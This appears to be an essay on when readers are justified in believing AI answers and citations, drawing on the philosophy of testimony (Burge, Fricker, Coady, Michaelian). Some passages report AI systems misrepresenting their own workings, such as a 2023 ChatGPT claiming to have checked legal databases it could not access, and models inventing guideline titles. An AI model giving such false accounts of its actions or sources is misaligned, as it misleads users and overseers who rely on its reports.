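# When to take an AI system's testimony on trust

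## Testimony and AI answers that cite sources

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone, in speech or writing, that something is so, as a ground for believing it. Court testimony is one case. Parents also testify when they tell a child her date of birth, as do a passer-by giving directions to a restaurant and a teacher instructing a class. Robin Hill, who lectures in computer science at the University of Wyoming, gives these examples in Communications of the ACM and notes that much of what people know, perhaps most of it, reached them this way. Very few people have measured the distance to the Moon, and anyone who tried to confirm the date of a battle would soon be reading someone else's account. If testimony could not justify belief, most people would have to give up nearly all the history, science and geography they think they know.

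People now learn things from AI systems too. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Many of these systems link to sources for their answers, and a reader can easily believe an answer without opening any of them. Whether that belief is justified depends partly on what justification requires and partly on how the system produced the answer and its citations.

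### Justification, knowledge and defeaters

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. Knowledge also requires truth, so nobody can know that a train leaves at nine if it leaves at ten. Suppose a traveller reads on the official timetable that her train leaves at nine, and an hour later the operator moves it to ten without notice. Her belief that it leaves at nine is now false but still justified, while a friend who guessed ten has a true belief without justification. Likewise, whether an AI answer is correct does not determine whether a reader is reasonable in believing it.

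Philosophers use "speaker" for a person who tells someone something and "hearer" for the person told, including in writing. Calling an AI system a speaker leaves open whether it truly testifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with two cases. In the first, a friend whom you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you have no reason to doubt it. Your belief is clearly justified. In the second, a stranger tells you the same thing. You have no reason to doubt the stranger either, but you have no particular reason to rely on them, so it is much less clear whether your belief is justified. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that she may believe it unless something counts against it.

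That "something" is a defeater, a reason to doubt a statement or its source that removes justification one would otherwise have. Suppose you hear on the radio that bad weather postponed last night's match. This is direct evidence against what your friend told you. If you learn instead that your friend slept through the match and guessed the result, you have no evidence that your team lost, but your friend's word is no longer a good reason to think it won. A defeater can itself be defeated. If the radio report turns out to concern a different match, your original justification returns, which is why philosophers usually specify that the hearer must have no *undefeated* defeater. Both sides accept this requirement but disagree about what else the hearer needs.

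### A question about two medicines

A woman with no medical training takes one medicine and is thinking of taking another. She asks an AI system whether she can take them together. It answers yes, names a clinical guideline (a medical body's advice to clinicians on treatment) and links to a study, and she believes the answer.

She may be trusting several things here without separating them:

- the system's claim, that the two medicines are safe together
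- its report of the source, that the study found this
- the source, meaning the study itself and the people who carried it out

Each can fail while the others hold. The medicines may be safe together even though the linked study never tested the pair, in which case the claim is true but the system's report of the study is false. The system may also report a poor study accurately. And if a sound study tested a single dose of each medicine in healthy young volunteers, but the reader is seventy and will take both every day, the claim may be false for her even though the system reported the finding correctly.

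*Citation support* refers to whether the cited source says what the AI system cites it for. Even when citation support is good, the reader still relies on testimony. If the source is a clinical study, for example, she was not in the clinic and has to trust the researchers' account of what happened there. Unless she opens the study, she also relies on the AI system to report that account accurately.

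### How the answer comes about

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe the core of that training in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. The model receives a sequence of words and predicts the next one. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word, adjusts the model's internal weights according to the difference, and repeats this until the predictions are accurate enough. When a reader asks a question, the model produces a continuation of it piece by piece.

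A model that answers from training alone does not look up any documents. It produces the name of a clinical guideline the same way it produces every other word, because the name fits the text that came before. If the guideline is famous, it will have appeared often in the training text, and the name may well be right. But the model can also produce a plausible title for a guideline that does not exist. Hill suggests that a chatbot's answer at least carries some information about what many people say on a topic. That information has some value for common medicines, but much less for a pair of medicines that few people have written about.

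Alternatively, the system can search for documents before the model writes its answer. According to Google's developer documentation, a Gemini model first assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it generates one or more search queries, which run automatically. The model then processes the results and writes a response, which the user receives with citations tied to particular passages. For the medicines question, the queries might pair the two drug names with the word "interaction", and the results might include a regulator's leaflet, a hospital's advice page and the abstract of a study.

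Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model continues from the retrieved text as well as the question, so the study's wording now affects the answer's wording, along with what the model learned in training. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) say that the typical design instructs the model to base its output solely on the retrieved documents. The model may not follow that instruction, so a sentence that came mostly from training can appear beside a link to a retrieved page. They also point out that retrieval does not produce citations by itself, so developers have to add a mechanism for that.

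Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such mechanism, for documents that a user supplies. Software splits each document into sentences. As Claude, the company's model, writes its answer, it also writes references in a fixed format to the sentences that support each claim. Software then turns those references into quoted text and a location in the document. The reader can go straight to the passage but still has to judge whether it supports the claim. For web searches, Anthropic's search tool returns up to 150 characters of cited text, which might show that a study mentions both medicines but not the doses.

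A third method attaches sources after the answer is written. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with citing during writing, when a model chooses each citation based on the text so far and any evidence it has retrieved. A post-hoc system instead goes over the complete draft and adds or verifies citations. This second pass can be done without the model that wrote the draft. Google's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a tool that accepts any text, whether written by a person or a machine, along with up to 200 reference passages. It treats each sentence as one claim and adds a citation only if the passages support the whole sentence. In Google's example, a sentence naming Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars of *Titanic* gets no citation because it is right about Winslet but wrong about Pitt.

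A tool like that may do well on citation support, but it had no part in producing the sentences, so its citations cannot show where the sentences came from. *Citation faithfulness*, a separate property, is whether the AI system's answer depended on the cited source rather than having the source attached afterwards. A student who writes an essay from memory and then goes to the library for footnotes may get every footnote right, but the footnotes don't explain why she wrote what she wrote, and because she is looking for support, she may overlook books that disagree with her. In the medicines case, a system that has already drafted "yes" and then looks for a matching study could find one that reported no harm and miss the reports of patients who fell ill.

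Some after-the-fact methods try to recover which sources the answer depended on. According to *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), they trace sources through signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, which show how strongly the model weighted different parts of the text it was processing. This takes extra computation.

### What current products do

The large companies' 2026 documentation usually describes systems that search before they write. OpenAI and Microsoft both say that web search happens before the model generates its response, which then includes inline citations. Google says that, for the AI-written answers in its search engine, its systems retrieve pages, use them to generate a response, and show links to pages that support it. Searching first is also more common in research. Schreieder and colleagues found that, of the methods that use outside sources, 58% retrieve before writing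 and 18% find sources afterwards. They counted methods in research papers up to February 2025, not products.

Some products also add citations late, sometimes in a milder form. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a default mode in which the company's model writes the entire answer before adding citations, and a faster mode in which it adds them as it writes. In both modes the model has the documents in its input while it writes, so the answer can depend on them even when the citations come last.

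A product that can search does not always do so. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a question depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it draws on "stable knowledge", which includes established facts and the fundamentals of science. A question about two old and common medicines could fall into either category. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says that some responses from its consumer chatbot come with no sources, and that the links may lead to content "related to parts of" the response, which does not guarantee that the content supports it.

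So in the example, the guideline's name could have come from training and the study's link from a search, though both look like references on the screen. Asking the system which is which may not help, since Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. The visible citations also don't show everything that went into an answer. OpenAI tells developers that the model often consults more pages than it cites, and lets them retrieve the full list. If an uncited page advised against combining the medicines, the reader would not learn of it from the citations.

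### Trusting an answer, checking it, or using it as a lead

If the reader believes the medicines are safe together because the system said so, she believes it on trust. This is still true if the citations impressed her but she opened none of them.

She could check the answer instead. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. It advises them to open a cited source, check its date and whether it supports the answer, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. Following the link shows that the study exists, and reading its summary may show whether it tested these two medicines. Neither shows whether the study was any good. A reader with no medical training may be unable to judge that, in which case she has to trust the researchers and the journal.

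Or she could hold off on believing the answer, write down the name of the guideline and take it to a pharmacist. The answer hardly needs to be reliable if she uses it only as a lead, because checking a bad lead would waste a few minutes, whereas she could end up in hospital if she believed a wrong answer.

People may overestimate how well they can judge AI health answers without a pharmacist. In KFF's poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, compared with 80% for information from a doctor or other health care provider. The poll measured confidence, not skill, and a layperson could not tell from the wording of a fluent answer about drug interactions that it was wrong.

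The question is when a reader is justified in believing an AI system's answer on trust, and how much its citations change that. Four views bear on the first part: that people may believe what they are told by default, that the hearer must assess the speaker (Elizabeth Fricker), that speaker and hearer must both contribute (Jennifer Lackey), and that machines do not testify at all. The section then covers what citations can add to a reader's justification, how accurate they are, how they affect people's trust, and whether they let people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable than they are.

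## The view that people may believe what they are told by default

Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told if they have no reason to doubt it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces the view with the example of a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, and that Spokane is in Washington State. On this view, a listener who has never heard of Spokane may believe her. Critics such as Elizabeth Fricker think this permits gullibility. Anti-reductionists have good arguments about human testimony, but it is less clear that those arguments apply to language models.

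### Reid's parallel and Coady's circle

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared testimony with perception. Someone who sees a tree may believe it is there without first proving that her eyes work, and Reid thought she may rely on other people's words in much the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the idea, God or nature has given people a disposition to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, along with some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

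Only the hearer's disposition to believe carries over unchanged from human speakers to AI systems. Any tendency a language model has to produce true sentences comes from its training, not from human nature, though on some topics it may be stronger than most people's. The hearer's sense of when to be suspicious may help her less, because people notice hesitation, fidgeting and tone of voice, which a chatbot's typed reply lacks. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

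The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that hearers don't need independent evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Suppose a woman checks what Alice told her by asking Bill, then asks Carly whether Bill is trustworthy. Eventually she must either return to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or keep finding new people to ask. She could check the facts herself, but nobody has the time or equipment to confirm enough of history, medicine and biology. If justification required this evidence, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything they were told.

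This is a strong argument, but it gives less reason to trust AI systems by default than it might seem to. Someone who already trusts people can use their testimony to test a machine. She could ask a chatbot fifty questions about medicines and compare its answers with a pharmacist's reference book. She would be relying on the people who wrote the book, but the test would not be circular, because she would not be using the chatbot's own testimony to check it. So people may have to take some testimony on trust before they can check any, but they don't have to trust every new source. The test would be circular if language models had written the reference books too.

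### Burge's Acceptance Principle

The philosopher Tyler Burge tried to explain why this default right exists in his 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that she understands, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The principle applies to assertions and reports, but not to questions or lines in a play.

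Burge uses "warrant" for what makes a belief reasonable, and he distinguishes two kinds. A justification, in his narrow sense of the word, involves reasons, as when a detective infers from muddy boots that the suspect went outside. An entitlement is a warrant without reasons, and it need not be "understood by or even accessible to" the person who has it (quoted in Herbert 2025, *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*). A four-year-old who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there, though she could not say why anyone should trust her eyesight.

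Burge later changed parts of this account but kept the Acceptance Principle. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that by 2011 Burge based the distinction on whether reasons are at work in the belief, whether or not the believer can access them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* adds that he withdrew his claim that testimony can support a belief without help from the senses, since the hearer must at least hear or read the words.

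Hearers do not have to reason from the principle, or even know of it. Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's book of that name, explains that people form beliefs in line with it instinctively and that philosophers state it to describe the right people already have. A reader who has never wondered whether chatbots deserve trust could therefore still be entitled to believe one, if the right extends that far. That depends on Burge's argument for it:

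1. An intelligible statement, presented as true, is a sign of a rational source, because expressing thoughts in this way normally takes a being with beliefs and intentions that uses reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth. Such a being has many reliable beliefs, and when it exercises reason it does not make assertions on matters where it lacks competence.
3. An intelligible statement presented as true is therefore a sign of truth, and a hearer may believe it unless she has a stronger reason not to.

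Burge saw that lying threatens the second step, since rational people lie when it suits them. He replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be serving her own interests sensibly, but she goes against that function. A hearer with no special grounds for suspicion may presume that a speaker is not going against it.

Graham grants the Acceptance Principle but doubts this defence of it, because things can have functions that they do not perform reliably. A rabbit's alarm response has the function of detecting danger even if most of its alarms are false. Similarly, reason could have the function of presenting truth even if rational speakers don't usually tell the truth. If Graham is right, the default right must rest at least partly on how honest and competent speakers actually are.

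### Clocks, computers and an opaque genius

Graham notes that the argument applies to a Martian or "an intelligent blob" as much as to a human being, so it does not exclude an AI system simply because it is a machine. Jennifer Lackey's example of a notebook dropped by aliens challenges applying the argument this broadly.

In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, Burge (1997) did exclude some machines, holding that people are not entitled to understand a clock's output as an assertion or any other expression of reason. People can rely on clocks, but on different grounds, such as having found that clocks usually keep time.

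A year later, in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds", Burge treated a computer more favourably. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used one to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Duede and Davey (2024) recount this history in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Appel and Haken had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which the computer took more than a month to check. The proof was too long for any human to survey. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only as they might know an experimental result, because they had to assume that the computer was reliable.

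Burge disagreed. A mathematician in the middle of a proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step without first testing that memory. Burge counted the computer, like memory and unlike a thermometer, as a resource for reasoning. He therefore thought Appel and Haken were entitled to accept its print-outs as long as they had no reason to think it was malfunctioning.

According to Duede and Davey, this works because the program did what its makers would have done by hand, only faster. The makers could in principle have said at any moment which case it was checking and how. Duede and Davey contrast this with Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Listeners lack the same kind of warrant for believing the genius, though a good enough track record would give them inductive grounds. Duede and Davey think language models resemble the genius. Engineers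 understand the training procedure, but in general nobody can state the rules by which the trained model turns a question into an answer.

They offer mathematicians a way around this. If a model writes a full proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step as a human would, so the mathematician can rely on that program instead of the model. They leave open whether other sciences could have something similar, but a reader asking about two medicines has no such program.

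Opacity does not determine whether her belief is justified, though. Duede and Davey are concerned with a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone, and a belief about medicines can be justified without being a priori. People are opaque to one another too. A tourist cannot trace how a passer-by arrived at "second left after the bridge", and the Acceptance Principle does not require him to, but he can assume that the passer-by is a rational being who means what she says.

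### Fluent text from a language model

Until recently, a page of sensible new prose almost always had a human author, so readers could safely take fluency as a sign of one. Now a language model can produce such a page too, and Burge's argument covers that page only if it still has a rational source somewhere.

The person whose competence supports an AI system's statement might be whoever wrote the text that the model learned from or retrieved. When a system copies a sentence from a regulator's leaflet, it passes on something that a competent person presented as true. But if a user asks about two medicines, the answer "yes, you can take them together" might combine a leaflet on one with a web page about the other. Perhaps nobody has ever asserted that the two can be taken together, and no author's competence supports the answer.

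The other candidate for the rational source is the model itself. Language models now contribute new results in mathematics, so some of what they do may count as reasoning. But Burge's second step also requires a rational source to refrain from making assertions where it is not competent. A model fails this requirement when it produces a plausible title for a guideline that does not exist. People bluff too, but a person who can discuss drug metabolism in detail seldom invents guidelines, whereas a model may do both in the same confident prose.

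A reader who knows that a language model wrote an answer has a reason to discount its fluency as a sign of competence. This weakens her grounds for believing the answer without suggesting that it is false. Similarly, learning that a friend slept through a match is a reason not to rely on the friend's report of it, but not evidence that the report is wrong.

A reader who does not know that an AI wrote a text can still be entitled to believe it. As Graham explains, Burge ties entitlement to a capacity that is reliable in normal conditions. For understanding speech, these include the conditions in which people learned their language. The entitlement survives in abnormal conditions until the hearer has reason to think that something is wrong. A woman who reads an AI-written page that she takes to be a pharmacist's therefore keeps her entitlement. If she instead opens a chatbot and types in a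 question, she cannot claim entitlement on this ground, because she knows that an AI is answering.

Anti-reductionists can also defend the default right without Burge's argument. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Graham points out that a reliabilist could accept the Acceptance Principle simply because believing what one is told tends to produce true beliefs. The right would then extend to AI answers wherever they are reliable enough, whether or not the system is rational. This defense is more promising for AI systems than Burge's, but it makes the right depend on how often they are correct.

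### How much known error removes the right

The Acceptance Principle has an exception for "stronger reasons". These could be only the reasons the hearer has, or also those she ought to have. Herbert favours the first reading, citing Burge's later remark that such reasons, called defeaters, must be available to the person. On that reading, a study of AI errors doesn't affect a reader's right to accept what an AI system tells her if she has never come across it, but she may lose that right when she reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some anti-reductionists also require hearers to be on the lookout for defeaters. They would deny the right to a reader who hasn't seen the study but would have dismissed it if she had.

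The principle does not specify the error rate at which someone loses the default right to believe a source, but some limits follow from the view itself. Knowing that a source is sometimes wrong cannot be enough to remove the right, because everyone knows this about people, and the right would then never apply. A reader does lose the right if she knows that half of a system's yes-or-no answers to questions like hers are wrong, because those answers are no more reliable than a coin toss.

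Between these extremes, a reader who knows the error rate should rely mostly on that rate rather than on the default. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, she has a positive reason to believe the next one. If one in five is wrong, she can think that the answer is probably right, but she should not simply believe it, just as she would not simply believe a friend who got one in five train times wrong. Any exact cut-off between those figures would be arbitrary. What she should do also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. Even at one in a hundred, she could reasonably believe that her medicines are safe to take together and still phone the pharmacist to check.

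The knowledge must also be specific enough to bear on her question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system answers 1,000 health questions and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%:

| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common health matters | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Unusual pairs of medicines | 100 | 32 | 32% |

A reader who knows only the 5% figure has a weak reason to doubt the answer about her two medicines. If she knows the 32% figure and that her pair is unusual, she has a strong reason, and she no longer has the default right to believe the answer. But if nearly all 32 errors were false alarms about harmless pairs, they would cast little doubt on a "yes". The figure would also give her much less reason for doubt if she learned that the test used a two-year-old model without web search, while hers searches the web before answering. General warnings,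 such as OpenAI's advice that citations can be incorrect, are too vague to remove the default right by themselves.

Now suppose she knows she is using an AI system but knows nothing about its record. Burge's argument gives her little support, because she has reason to discount the fluency of the answer. On the reliabilist version, she is justified if systems like this one are reliable on such questions, even though she cannot tell whether they are. Anti-reductionists accept the same about eyesight, but few people have as much experience with a chatbot's answers about drug interactions as with their own eyes.

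### Too easy or too hard

*On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce, 2022) sets out a dilemma for every theory of testimony, adapted from the philosopher John Greco. If hearers don't need evidence other than testimony, knowledge comes too easily, since a police investigator could gain it by taking an uncooperative witness at his word. But requiring such evidence makes knowledge too hard to get, because a small child could not learn from her father that there is milk in the fridge.

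Greco defends anti-reductionism by giving up the claim that hearers *never* need such evidence. Greco argues that a community has to both acquire good information and share it among its members. The investigator needs evidence because she is deciding what information to let into the community, while the child can just believe his father, who is passing on what the family already knows. Croce objects that this depends on where one draws the community's boundary. If the witness and the investigator belong to the same city, the witness is also sharing something that a member already knows, and the investigator could simply believe him.

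Croce thinks that anti-reductionists can escape the dilemma without Greco's distinction. One way is to appeal to defeaters. The investigator knows that this witness may be hiding something, so the ordinary exception to the default right to believe what one is told applies to her, while the child has no comparable reason to doubt her father.

Both replies are harder to apply to AI answers. A system that repeats a national guideline is sharing what pharmacists already know, but one that works out an answer for a pair of medicines nobody has studied is introducing a new claim, and the reader may be the only person who can stop it. She may not be able to tell which the system has done. She may also lack defeaters. Investigators learn early that witnesses lie, but a patient may have no idea how often a chatbot is wrong about drug interactions.

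## Fricker's view that the hearer must assess the speaker

A reductionist would want the patient to have some reason to trust the chatbot before she believes its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces reductionism at least to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume and divides it into a global and a local form.

Suppose a friend tells you that he got a puppy. According to global reductionists, you may believe him because you heard him say so, you remember that most of what people told you in the past turned out to be true, and you infer that this is probably true as well. In this way testimony "reduces" to perception, memory and inference. Coady's circularity argument is a problem for this view, since nobody could check enough of what people say without relying on what other people say. Testimony also varies too much in reliability for an average to be much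 help. Some friends may be unreliable about politics even though they probably know what music they like.

Local reductionists instead think you need reasons to trust this friend on this occasion. You have such reasons if he has told you about new pets before and each time you went round and saw the animal. Elizabeth Fricker defends local reductionism in *Against Gullibility* (1994).

### The argument for a default right to trust

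Fricker's target is a pair of claims that she also finds in the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy. The *presumptive right thesis* is that a hearer may assume, without evidence, that any speaker is trustworthy unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. The *Negative Claim* is that hearers generally cannot get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy. The Negative Claim supports the presumptive right thesis as follows:

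1. People can and often do gain knowledge from testimony.
2. Hearers generally cannot confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy (the Negative Claim).
3. People therefore gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a presumptive right to trust speakers.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker accepts the first step and rejects the Negative Claim. She agrees that nobody can independently confirm that testimony *in general* is reliable, because children have to trust people before they can acquire a language or a picture of the world. But a hearer deciding whether to believe one speaker does not need to confirm this. Even if most statements are true, this speaker may have a motive to lie. Someone who is wrong about most things can still be trusted on what she had for breakfast, and a normally careful person may be unreliable about her own divorce.

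Fricker claims only that hearers *can* have evidence of this local kind, not that they always do. She also calls her paper one half of a refutation. It answers one argument for the presumptive right, but not the arguments from the nature of language and understanding, which she rejects without discussing in detail. Burge's argument from rational sources therefore needs a separate reply.

Fricker requires the hearer to check a speaker without circularity, which she takes to mean without relying on *that speaker's* testimony. The hearer may use whatever else she knows, including things she learned from other people. This is milder than the usual reductionist requirement that the hearer's reasons not rest on testimony, which sounds almost impossible to satisfy. Under Fricker's requirement, a patient could count a published test of a chatbot's drug advice as a reason to believe the chatbot, even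 though she has only the testers' word for the results.

### Trustworthiness and monitoring

Fricker holds that a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement if she is sincere in making it and competent on the matter. Competence here means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true. A hearer who knows that the speaker is both sincere and competent can infer that the statement is true.

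Fricker wants evidence of trustworthiness to be evidence about the speaker, so that the hearer could learn something from him that she didn't already know. A seemingly simpler definition, on which a speaker is trustworthy if his statement is true if he makes it, doesn't require this. Suppose a pharmacist already knows that two medicines are safe together and overhears a stranger on a bus say so. By that definition she could count him as trustworthy, even though she has no idea whether he knew it or guessed.

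Hearers gather this evidence by monitoring the speaker. A hearer monitors if she would notice and respond to any signs of insincerity or incompetence. Fricker does not expect her to investigate every speaker in depth. Most monitoring happens unconsciously, and the hearer may be able to say no more in her defence than that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal".

While monitoring the speaker, the hearer may presume that he is sincere. She may also presume that he is competent on matters that people are nearly always right about, such as their own names, where they work and familiar objects in front of them. On anything else, she needs specific knowledge of his abilities or circumstances. She may therefore believe a stranger who tells her his name, but not one who tells her that two medicines are safe together.

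These presumptions differ from the presumptive right because they depend on what the hearer would have done if something had been wrong. Suppose two people believe the same honest stranger, who shows no sign of dishonesty, but only one of them would have noticed such a sign. On Fricker's view, only that person is justified.

Critics say this still demands too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traveller who arrives in a new country and asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger or about how honest people there usually are. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that she can draw on the context. For example, someone carrying shopping bags probably lives nearby and has no obvious reason to mislead her.

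Fricker thinks a speaker's track record helps a hearer assess her, but that it is better to work out why she said what she said. She illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects the farmer to feed it every morning because he always has, but one day he wrings its neck. A chicken that understood the farmer's motives would have been less surprised. Readers of AI answers are mostly in the chicken's position, because they have no good psychological theory of a language model. A track record may therefore be the best evidence they can get.

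Young children are a harder case for Fricker. A small child who believes her father when he says there is milk in the fridge may not yet understand that people can say false things, so she cannot assess him or defend her belief. In a note, Fricker asks whether her theory is unkind to children. She answers that they learn to lie very early, and so may soon grasp that others can lie too. She suggests that anyone who still finds the theory too demanding may really object to the idea that knowledge requires justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she proposed a mixed view in 1995, on which adults need positive reasons but developing children do not. This exception does not cover an adult who is new to chatbots, because she knows that a source can be wrong, even if she has as little experience of chatbots as a child has of people.

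### Can people tell when someone is lying?

Monitoring would be of little use if people could not detect dishonesty. In the usual experiment, as Herbert describes it, students watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say whether each one is telling the truth. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2009) cites reviews that found average accuracies between 54% and 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

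Michaelian accepts that people monitor speakers and that lies have some outward signs. Liars tend to speak in a higher-pitched voice, give fewer details and move their hands less. But people mostly watch for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting and looking away, which don't appear to be related to lying.

People also lean towards believing what they hear. In the studies that Michaelian uses, they judged 77.9% of honest statements to be honest, but also 65.1% of lies. Since a hearer forms a belief only when she judges the speaker honest, Michaelian asks how many of the statements she accepts are honest. With those rates, the results for 1,000 statements would be:

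| Honest statements out of 1,000 | Statements a monitoring hearer accepts | Share of accepted statements that are honest | Share if she accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 715 | 54.5% | 50% |
| 900 | 766 | 91.5% | 90% |

Monitoring barely improves on blind trust in either case. When 900 statements are honest, the monitoring hearer rejects 35 lies but also 199 honest statements. Michaelian suggests that people might even do better to trust blindly.

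People seldom discover lies by watching the speaker. Michaelian cites a 2002 study in which Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people about lies they had discovered. Information from a third party helped expose about 52% of the lies and physical evidence about 31%, while the liar's behaviour alone was enough in about 2%. People detected fewer than 15% of the lies when they were told. Michaelian concludes that if most speakers are honest, beliefs from testimony can be justified immediately, but that many become knowledge only later, once enough time has passed that a lie would probably have come out.

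Herbert uses similar evidence to argue that monitoring is redundant. If 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, someone who wants mostly red marbles can pick them blindfolded. Similarly, if most speakers are honest, a hearer who believes everyone will mostly believe honest statements. Herbert thinks social norms keep most speakers honest. Liars tend to feel guilt or shame, the people they deceive resent them, and others may disapprove or refuse to help them. Many people also internalise the norm and tell the truth even when nobody would catch them lying.

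A defender of monitoring could reply that it is still slightly more reliable than blind trust. Herbert answers that knowledge doesn't require the most reliable method available. If shops sold spectacles that gave better-than-human vision, people without them would still know what they saw.

Herbert's argument works against anyone who values monitoring only because it makes beliefs reliable. Fricker also wants the hearer to be able to defend her belief, and a person who would have believed any lie cannot do that, even if she lives among honest people. Herbert allows for a defence of this kind. So the redundancy argument does not refute Fricker, but it means she cannot argue from reliability alone.

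### Fricker's reply

In *Unreliable Testimony* (2013), Fricker answers the philosopher Joseph Shieber, who had drawn similarly pessimistic conclusions from the lie-detection studies. She imagines researchers who test eyesight in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors. The subjects would make many mistakes, but this would not show that eyesight is unreliable at home. The lie-detection studies also put people in an unusual situation, watching a stranger on video for a few seconds. In everyday life, hearers often know something about the speaker and can ask whether he has a motive to lie. They can also treat a statement with some doubt, without having to classify it as true or false.

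Hearers can judge a speaker's competence by the speaker's social role. A patient believes a doctor rather than a neighbour about her illness, and a driver believes the mechanic in oily overalls. This works in a reasonably well-ordered society, but it would fail badly if medical schools graduated frauds.

Fricker is right that the experiments do not show that people fail at monitoring in ordinary life, but she does not show that they succeed, and she concedes that many hearers may be needlessly gullible. The study of everyday lies is not encouraging for her either, since people caught the lie from what they already knew in only about 2% of the cases they reported. However, the researchers acknowledged serious limitations, and a survey of discovered lies leaves out those that people never discovered.

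Fricker's better point is that blind trust works only while nearly everyone around the hearer is honest, and that can change. Her example is Ella, a teenager whose friends rarely lie and look guilty when they do. Ella can spot their lies, but when she moves to a school full of practised liars, that skill is no longer enough. A hearer who also considers motives and credentials can cope with more such changes than one who believes whatever people tell her. Switching from asking people to asking an AI system is a bigger change than Ella's change of school.

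### Whether human honesty is a guide to AI honesty

Herbert's argument concerns people, and the norms behind it apply poorly to AI systems. A chatbot that misleads someone about her medicines does not lose her friendship or a neighbour's help, and there is no good evidence that it feels guilty. The company behind it does face pressure, because false answers can drive away customers and bring lawsuits. It may also train its models on people's ratings of their answers, but raters can reward the truth only where they recognise it. The company mostly hears about the errors that users notice, and usually does not know when its chatbot has given a particular woman the wrong answer about whether her medicines are safe together. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its developers may have improved it generally or merely patched that answer.

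AI answers may be true more often than human ones, for instance because the system was trained on good text or can search. But a reader would have to learn this from tests of AI systems, not from how honest people are. She also needs to know whether the system is competent on the topic, since a system with no tendency to deceive can still be badly wrong about a drug.

Fricker's own presumptions do not automatically apply to AI systems either. She bases them on facts about people, namely that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere and that people are nearly always right about everyday matters. Hearers could not presume this in a community where it was false. Common sense about people is a poor guide to what language models get right. Almost anyone can tell you accurately what she did this morning, but Google warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works. A model may be more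 reliable on the causes of the First World War than on how it found its last citation.

The presumption of competence does not cover drug interactions, even when the speaker is human. So on Fricker's view, a reader who knows nothing about a system's record on such questions is not justified in believing its "yes". This seems sensible because, as Fricker notes, people are less ready to accept a statement without checking the speaker's credentials when a lot depends on it.

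### Magnus's five methods

To monitor a chatbot, a reader needs a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Magnus argues that five methods people use to judge what they read online all work badly with chatbots. The examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT often answered from training alone, so some of the objections apply less well to systems that search and check.

People often believe a claim because it comes from an established authority, such as a medicines regulator. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it models how people talk but has no independent model of the world they talk about. It therefore produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, since a liar keeps the truth in mind.

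Magnus discusses one possible counterexample. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot learns from far more than game records, so discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello* could also influence the move it recommends.

Of the five objections, this one has weakened the most over time. In 2023 ChatGPT told a lawyer that it had checked legal databases when it had no way to do so, but many current systems can look documents up. Language models' new results in mathematics are also hard to explain if the models only imitate how mathematicians talk. And a source can be an authority without caring about truth, as an accurate clock is an authority on the time. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly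 meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge, but not internalist ones, which roughly require reasons that the knower can access.

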